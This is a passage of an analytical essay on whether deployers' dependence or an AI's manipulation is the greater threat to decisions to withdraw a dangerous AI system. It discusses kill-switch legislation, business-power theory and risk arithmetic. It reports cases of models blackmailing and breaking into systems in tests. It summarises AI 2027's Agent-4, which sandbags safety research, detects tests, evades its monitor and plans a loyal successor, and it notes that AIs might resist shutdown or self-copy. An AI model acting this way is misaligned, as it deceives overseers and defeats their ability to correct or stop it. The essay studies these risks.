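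Slower adoption reduces dependence. A company could let a new model take over one process in ten for the first year and leave the other nine unchanged. This is a crude version of the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. If a fault appeared in that year, the company would have little to rebuild. The limit is hard to maintain when competitors adopt faster, and it gives little protection against a fault that takes longer than a year to appear.

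A cap on sales also does nothing to reduce a developer's reliance on its own models. California's recommendations address that reliance more directly. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, and the state could restrict that research if it carried a catastrophic risk.

### When the substitute has the same fault

The calculation so far assumes that the alternative is harmless. If *p*′ is the probability that the substitute is dangerous too, and it could do the same damage, switching removes only the difference between the two risks. Deployers then keep the original system if

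*B* + *C* > (*p* − *p*′)*L*

In the example, deployers lose 15 by switching once a substitute is ready. If the original has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and the substitute a 4 per cent chance, switching avoids an expected loss of only 10, so well-informed deployers keep the original. If the two are equally dangerous, switching does not improve safety, however little deployers lose by it.

Models from different developers could realistically share faults. Anthropic found similar behaviour when it tested other developers' models in its blackmail scenario, and in 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outsiders' systems during tests. Deployers who discover a serious fault in one model should therefore become more suspicious of its nearest rivals, just when they want to switch to one. A second supplier protects well against a price rise or a contract dispute like the Pentagon's,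 but less well against misalignment.

Substitutes that differ most from the suspect model, such as conventional software or trained people, are the least likely to have the same fault, but they will often do the work worse. An older model from the same developer may do it nearly as well but is more likely to have the fault. Because deployers have to choose a fallback before they know what the fault will be, a hospital might reasonably keep both a second AI system and some nurses who can work without AI.

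### Giving someone else the power to stop a system

Another option is to give the decision to someone who would not lose revenue or working tools if the system were withdrawn. The US government took that role in June 2026, when it used export-control law against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models, and because the company could not check users' nationalities at scale, it had to block everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

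In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

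A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue averages about $183 million a day, so the fine alone might not outweigh the income from a popular model. The government could also take the company to court.

The bill would do more to help withdraw a released system than to keep one from being released. The Secretary could give an order only after an incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding a capability from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The incident would also have to occur outside structured testing, so an alarming laboratory result would not be enough, and the decision to launch would remain with the developer.

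The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would apply to such a breach, because this one began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill's text does not settle the question. It defines a covered company partly by what the company sells, but defines a covered system only by how much computing went into it, so an unreleased model might be covered. It also describes red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken out are arguably no longer in one.

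In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to try again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses and he will be part of the House leadership. President Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. However, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

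A rival proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. That would help a company that wanted to stop a system and lacked the means, but not one that could not bear to lose the system. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked him. Paul warned that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

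California's plan would give the state a power closer to the one in Lieu's bill. The developer would first have to contain a fault, and the state could order a shutdown if the developer failed or refused to act. The order would stay in force during any court appeal. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the recommendations, however, nobody can easily disable models that are already running on independent outside servers.

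### The objection from disruption

Businesses object to shutdown powers mainly because they have built their work around AI systems. Barlet warns that an order could disrupt customers' workflows overnight and cause economic harm if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly asks what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical, and adds that criminals could steal the switch or fake an order to use it.

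The objection is a good reason to avoid crude shutdowns. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider graduated measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill itself doesn't require customers to have a working backup, and the earlier version may have the same fault.

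Supporters of shutdown powers answer that a reliable switch would encourage adoption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to brakes, which let people drive faster, and says developers would use their systems in higher-stakes markets. Barlet agrees that the right safeguards can increase confidence. If they are right, the law would also strengthen the objection over time, because more organisations would rely on systems they expected someone to be able to stop, and their reliance would be a reason not to stop those systems.

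### Medicines from banned factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long faced this conflict with medicines. When its inspectors find serious violations at a foreign factory, the agency can block the factory's products from entering the country. But it can exempt a medicine if blocking it would cause or worsen a shortage. Patients may then receive a drug from a factory whose other products the FDA blocks, sometimes after extra testing.

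The FDA doesn't sell the drug or earn anything from the factory, and its own inspectors found the violations. Officials who grant an exemption may be fully informed and still judge that patients would suffer more without the drug. These officials depend on the factory too, because they are responsible for the patients who need what it makes.

An AI regulator could end up in the same position, and could be even more reluctant than the developer to withdraw a system. Suppose the expected harm from a system is 100, the developer would lose 70 by withdrawing it, and its customers would lose another 60. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but ignored its customers' losses would withdraw the system. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would compare 130 with 100 and leave it in use. That may be the right decision at the time, but the regulator might have been able to withdraw the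 system if a substitute had been ready.

Extra testing is a more dependable compromise for medicines than it would be for AI. A laboratory can check a batch of tablets for contamination without affecting the result, but an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. The FDA can also look for another manufacturer whose factory doesn't have the same violations. An AI regulator would have to turn to other developers, whose models might share the fault that made the first one dangerous.

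## Arguments over which influence is the greater threat

Officials who exempt a medicine from an import ban know that its factory broke the rules, whereas a committee deceived by an AI system doesn't know there is anything to weigh. Few writers on AI compare these two failures directly. Those who worry about dependence mostly describe whole economies over many years, and those who worry about deception mostly describe one decision in one laboratory, so a fair comparison has to apply both arguments to the same release decision.

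### The case for indispensability

People can become dependent on an AI system even when nothing has gone wrong inside it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system scheming against them. They reason that companies serve people fairly well because they need workers and customers, and that governments do so because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Managers and ministers would bring this about just by adopting whatever works best. Manipulation by a misaligned system requires more to go wrong, because the system must have a reason to mislead its deployers and the skill to do it, and they must fall for it.

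Kulveit and his co-authors answer the objection that depending on a harmless system does no harm by locating the harm in institutions. They point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might behave the same way, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. This is a different danger, though, and no committee could prevent it by withholding a faulty system, because none of the systems would be faulty.

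If the concern is misalignment, dependence on an AI system does harm only when that system or its replacement is misaligned. Replacement makes this more likely than it may seem, because suppliers retire old models and a company that has arranged its work around one version will usually adopt the next. A company that came to depend on a harmless model then has to rely on one that nobody has used for long.

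Dependence can still influence deployers who are fully informed. Learning the truth undoes most manipulation, but it doesn't remove a loss that deployers would really suffer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an extreme version of this argument. It warns that governments racing to build AI far beyond human ability might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of it if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. For comparison, it recounts that Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, and Compton answered three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as large. The paper bases its prediction of how officials would behave mostly on analogy with the Cold War, and gives no case in which a government knowingly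 took such a risk with AI.

People sometimes give up useful technologies once they understand the risks. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, and human cloning never became an industry. But countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas, and nobody's livelihood depended on cloning. These examples suggest that knowing the risks is enough to make people give up a technology when they can bear to lose it. Deployers who learned early that they were becoming dependent on an AI system could also still do something about it.

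Dependence on AI grows through ordinary use. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe AI systems that begin by writing emails, then supervise departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for anyone to follow. Once such systems set the pace of business, a company needs more of them to keep up, and its staff lose the skills to take over again. Hendrycks's group compares this dependence to reliance on a power grid, which nobody can shut off without severe consequences. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process can begin before a system can do the work. If employers and students expect AI to take over a profession, they stop paying for training in it, and the shortage of trained people then makes the AI necessary.

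Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how an organisation that deploys an AI system could keep legal authority over it and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, since a nominal right to do so may be of little use.

They also stress that this outcome isn't inevitable, because an organisation can keep fallback systems and skilled people and can rehearse the change. Managers have time to notice dependence because it grows slowly and leaves visible signs, such as unfilled posts and abandoned tools. Events so far partly support this view. The Pentagon says it removed Claude in seven months, and most of GPT-4o's users moved on once they had newer models they liked. But neither case involved dependence close to that of handing over the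 management of a supply chain.

Finally, dependence puts pressure on many deployers at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand more decisions to AI, and they expect the same of states that rely on people for defence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people lose control in everyday use of language models, suggests that the pressure will start earlier, because people will probably have to compete with other people who work with AI before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. A cautious company would feel this pressure even if its managers had never spoken to a chatbot.

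A system that relied on manipulation might not have to mislead each committee separately, so its disadvantage may be smaller than it seems. Thousands of organisations can use the same model, and many of them rely on the developer's tests instead of running their own. A model that fooled the developer would fool most of them as well.

### The case for manipulation

The main argument for treating manipulation as the greater threat is that it should favour the systems that a release decision is meant to stop. A misaligned system has a particular reason to mislead its testers, whereas people are drawn to useful systems whether or not they are safe.

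Suppose developers finish 100 systems, ten of which are dangerous. Honestly run tests catch eight of the ten and wrongly fail nine of the 90 safe ones.

| What happens | Systems released | Dangerous systems released | Systems the tests flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers follow honest tests | 83 | 2 | 17, of which 8 are dangerous |
| All the dangerous systems fool the tests | 91 | 10 | 9, all of them safe |
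| Developers need the systems too badly to act on the tests | 100 | 10 | 17, of which 8 are dangerous |

Ignoring the tests lets through as many dangerous systems as being fooled by them. Pressure to release useful systems can do this much harm if it is strong enough to override a bad result, even if it is no stronger for dangerous systems than for safe ones.

The pull of usefulness may not be neutral between aligned and misaligned systems. A misaligned system that aims to be released has a reason to be as useful as it can, though one that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Systems that aren't misaligned can also manipulate people. The adviser in Oberman's model, for example, flatters its user without any hidden goal.

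The last column of the table gives a better reason to fear manipulation. Developers who ignore the tests still have a list of 17 suspects, which includes eight of the ten dangerous systems. They can watch those systems more closely, keep them away from critical work and start looking for replacements. Developers who have been fooled have a list of nine systems, all of them safe, so their precautions miss every dangerous one. Manipulation removes the warning that would have made the loss from refusing release seem worth accepting.

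Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way people intervene, in which they detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Deception can stop them from detecting the problem, while dependence leaves them able to see it but makes the decision harder. Someone who has seen a problem can also tell a regulator, a journalist or the next board.

One good reply is that some safeguards work without any diagnosis, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. A limit on what a system may do, or a rule that shuts it down after any unexplained event, applies to a deceptive system as well as an honest one. Another is that dependence can also destroy warnings. Staff who no longer know how to do a job cannot easily tell when the system does it badly, and managers who would suffer from bad news may not look for it. A warning also achieves little if people ignore it for decades, as they largely have with climate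 change.

The other argument for fearing manipulation more is that a single success may be enough. A committee might turn down a system nine times and approve it on the tenth. If the system can then copy itself to other computers, or influence the training of its successors, refusing it later would not stop it. If each of 20 dangerous systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of fooling its testers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent.

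The same arithmetic can favour the deployers. A deceptive system has to keep deceiving people after its release, when it does far more work under far more varied conditions. If staff have a 5 per cent chance of catching it each month, it has only about a 29 per cent chance of going undetected for two years. Which calculation matters more depends on how quickly the system can do something irreversible. Dependence usually takes months or years to form, and people can change course at many points, whereas a capable system with access to the right computers might need only a few days to do irreversible harm.

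### Whether dependence is a threat at all

Some people would object to counting dependence as a threat. People depend on a system because it does something valuable, much as they depend on electricity or antibiotics. A hospital that keeps a slightly risky system because patients would die without it may be making the right choice. On this view, a release decision should weigh benefits against risks, so a large benefit that leads to release is a sign that the decision process works.

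This is a sound objection to treating every reluctant withdrawal as a failure, but it is weaker when the people who benefit are not the people at risk. It also takes the present alternatives for granted. The hospital may be right to keep the system today even if it was wrong to let its nurses go last year. *Who's in Charge?* makes a related point about individuals, who can see their situation accurately and act on their own values, yet still live in circumstances that serve those values badly.

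Competition is supposed to limit the problem further. If several companies sell similar systems, customers can drop any one of them without giving up much, which gives the companies a reason to fix faults. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when users preferred rival models, which suggests that customers do switch.

Competition is less help to the companies that develop the systems. A hospital can switch suppliers to avoid a dangerous model, but a developer that withholds its own best model may fall behind. The more rivals it has, and the closer they are, the sooner that happens. Competition also doesn't reduce customers' dependence on AI in general. A law firm that can easily switch between five systems might still be unable to work without any of them, which would be a serious problem if all five had the same fault.

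### Why a ranking may mislead

It makes little sense to ask which influence did more damage when both were necessary for it. In the earlier example, managers depended on a system and put its danger at 6 per cent instead of 10. Correcting either the dependence or the estimate would have made them withdraw it, so the damage can't be divided between the two influences, as a ranking assumes.

Dependence can make people want to believe that a system is safe, and Oberman's theory explains how persuasion can also produce dependence. He measures a person's power by the best result the person can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. He proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, this guarantee never rises, and may fall, as the person follows more of the advice. This holds even if the adviser is kind and honest. The person may be better off with its help,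 but the good result then depends on the adviser staying kind and honest.

The adviser can build this reliance without giving any bad advice. It can flatter users, or make them feel they need help, while recommending what they already planned to do. A reviewer who compared the advice with the users' plans would find no difference and might conclude that the adviser had no influence. Its influence would show only later, when it recommended something else and users followed that advice.

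Small influences can also add up. Suppose the adviser can change what happens in each round by no more than 1 per cent, and each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the user. If each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, Oberman's general bound allows a total loss of up to 20 per cent of the most the user could ever gain. At 99 per cent, the bound rises to 100 per cent and so guarantees the user nothing. These are worst cases, and real losses could be far smaller, but they mean that a system might cause a large loss without one decisive lie. Limiting the user's reliance on the adviser would protect what the user can still guarantee, but it would not recover what the user had already lost by following the advice.

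People who have to divide a budget between better tests and better substitutes still need some ranking of the two threats. When a failure requires both influences, removing either one prevents it, so they can choose whichever is easier to remove. When some systems are released mainly because of deception and others mainly because people need them, it makes sense to ask which group is larger or does more harm. Because the two influences interact, that question is harder to answer from a single case.

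### The committee in AI 2027

Persuasion and indispensability are easier to separate in a fictional case, because readers can see what the system is hiding. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, written as a month-by-month story with two endings. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to do its research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which together make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, and after a leak to the press, a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

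The committee has a good deal of evidence, but no proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers have trained other models to scheme and found that their usual methods could not reliably detect or remove the scheming. Simulated attacks on Agent-4 have produced some worrying results, and probes that check inside the model for signs that it is thinking about deceiving the company keep raising alarms. Others at OpenBrain reply that both the probes and the simulated attacks are prone to false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with an older model, Agent-3, watching it.

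The committee also has a lot to lose by pausing, since a few months might use up OpenBrain's whole lead. Before Agent-4 arrives, its Chinese competitor is about two months behind, and AI speeds up the competitor's research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. The American government believes that small differences in AI will soon become large differences in military strength. The committee does have the means to stop, because OpenBrain and the government have already agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detects something suspicious.

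The committee sees mostly good work and good behaviour from Agent-4. Agent-4 recognises safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its usual tasks. It deliberately does poor work in the few areas of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Agent-3 runs the tests, but it can no longer follow Agent-4's internal language and is more concerned with looking good than with informing its overseers accurately. Agent-4 keeps working well in most areas partly because OpenBrain would notice a decline and correct it through training. Its usefulness therefore protects it from suspicion and gives the company a reason to keep it.

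According to Knowt's study notes *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the ending where the race continues, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other ending, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

The second ending comes close to testing what OpenBrain would do with full information. The race with China is just as important as before, but OpenBrain gives up its best system once it has proof. This suggests that ignorance matters a great deal in the first ending, where Agent-4's deception keeps the evidence inconclusive. But the race also matters there, because the committee has had several warnings and votes to continue while they remain unresolved. If OpenBrain had been two years ahead of everyone else, a few months of investigation would have seemed a small delay, and the same evidence might well have been enough for a pause.

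The story cannot show how often real committees would face such a choice, because AI Futures decided how ambiguous to make the evidence and how close to make the race. AI Futures has also had doubts about the shutdown. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), calls it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". If so, the committee might decide correctly and still fail, for a reason unrelated to persuasion or dependence. The later scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. OpenBrain's customers could then switch more easily, but OpenBrain would have even less time to investigate before it lost its lead.

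### Business power over governments

Political scientists have had a similar argument about business for decades. Companies can sway governments by lobbying, funding campaigns and supplying expert advice, which scholars call instrumental power. Governments also need companies to invest and employ people, which gives business structural power. Lobbying roughly corresponds to persuasion, and the need for investment to indispensability.

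Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, made the best-known argument that business has structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He observed that governments in market economies leave jobs, prices and growth largely to private companies. Voters blame the government if the economy does badly, but officials generally cannot order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements. Officials therefore listen to business leaders without the struggle other groups face to be heard, and consider their needs before anyone lobbies for them.

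In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the market punishes reforms automatically. When a government proposes a tax or regulation that owners expect to reduce profits, some of them invest less and unemployment rises. They need not intend to punish anybody, or even think about politics. Officials who understand this fully still have to consider the jobs. Lindblom's argument is very close to the claim that an AI system can stay in use without scheming.

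Lindblom thought business gained influence through persuasion as well as dependence. He argued that business uses its money to shape what citizens want, so voters rarely ask for the reforms that would trouble it most. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar, citing the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

One standard objection is that governments always need investment, but business does not always win. The political scientist David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies lost many battles over pollution and consumer safety around 1970, then regained influence later that decade, partly by organising themselves better. The government needed jobs throughout, so dependence alone can't explain these changes. Dependence may limit which policies governments consider, while lobbying and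 public opinion affect which of those they choose.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke tested these ideas on the bank rescues of October 2008 in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). Both governments wanted all their large banks, including the healthier ones, to accept public money together so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. In Washington, the Treasury Secretary called in the heads of nine major banks and made clear that they could not realistically refuse. All nine accepted, including some that said they didn't need the money. In London, HSBC declined and raised capital itself, which defeated the government's plan for an industry-wide rescue. The American government made a profit on its bank investments, while the British government made a loss.

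The American banks were well connected but could not refuse, which suggests that lobbying did not settle the matter. Both governments badly needed their banks to keep lending, so that need does not explain why HSBC could refuse and the American banks could not. Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to how much the banks needed the governments. The American banks depended on the American market for their future income, so they could not risk defying its regulators. HSBC could defy Britain's because it earned most of its revenue elsewhere. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that structural power is not always automatic, because a bank can also use it deliberately in a negotiation.

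Two countries over a few hectic weeks are a small sample, but the result fits Emerson's view that dependence runs in both directions. It suggests that, for AI, one should ask not only how much the deployer needs the system but also what the other side could do if the deployer refused. When one government threatens a developer with customers all over the world, the developer is in a position like HSBC's. An AI system that can run only on its developer's computers is more like the American banks, because it cannot operate anywhere else. It would lose that weakness if it could copy itself onto other computers and keep working there.

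AI systems differ from businesses in other ways. Bank managers can refuse an offer, while most AI systems do the same work whoever asks. Officials also know that lobbyists are paid to persuade them and can invite the lobbyists' opponents to reply. A committee reading an AI system's safety report may not notice an attempt to persuade it, and so may not seek a reply. Research on business therefore helps explain dependence more than hidden manipulation.

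### When each answer is more convincing

Hardly anyone can depend on a system before it has been used, so the decision whether to release it rests mainly on what the deployers believe. Manipulation is therefore the greater worry at a first release, although rivalry can make even an untried system hard to refuse. Dependence matters more as people build their work around the system, which a developer's own engineers may do before the public launch.

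Dependence is likely to become a problem at lower levels of ability than manipulation, because organisations can come to need a system that is far too clumsy to fool a careful tester. The Pentagon's analysts relied on Claude, and nobody suggested that it had tricked them into doing so. More capable systems would be more useful too, but they might also deceive people who could have caught earlier models. Manipulation could then become the greater threat if testing improves more slowly than the systems do, as it does in OpenBrain's case.

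If a dangerous system has good substitutes that don't share its fault, there is less reason to fear dependence on it, and manipulation becomes the main way it could stay in use.

Manipulation is the greater worry when a disaster would also harm the people deploying the system, since the system would usually have to hide the danger from them. The exception is the kind of race that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, in which officials knowingly take the risk.
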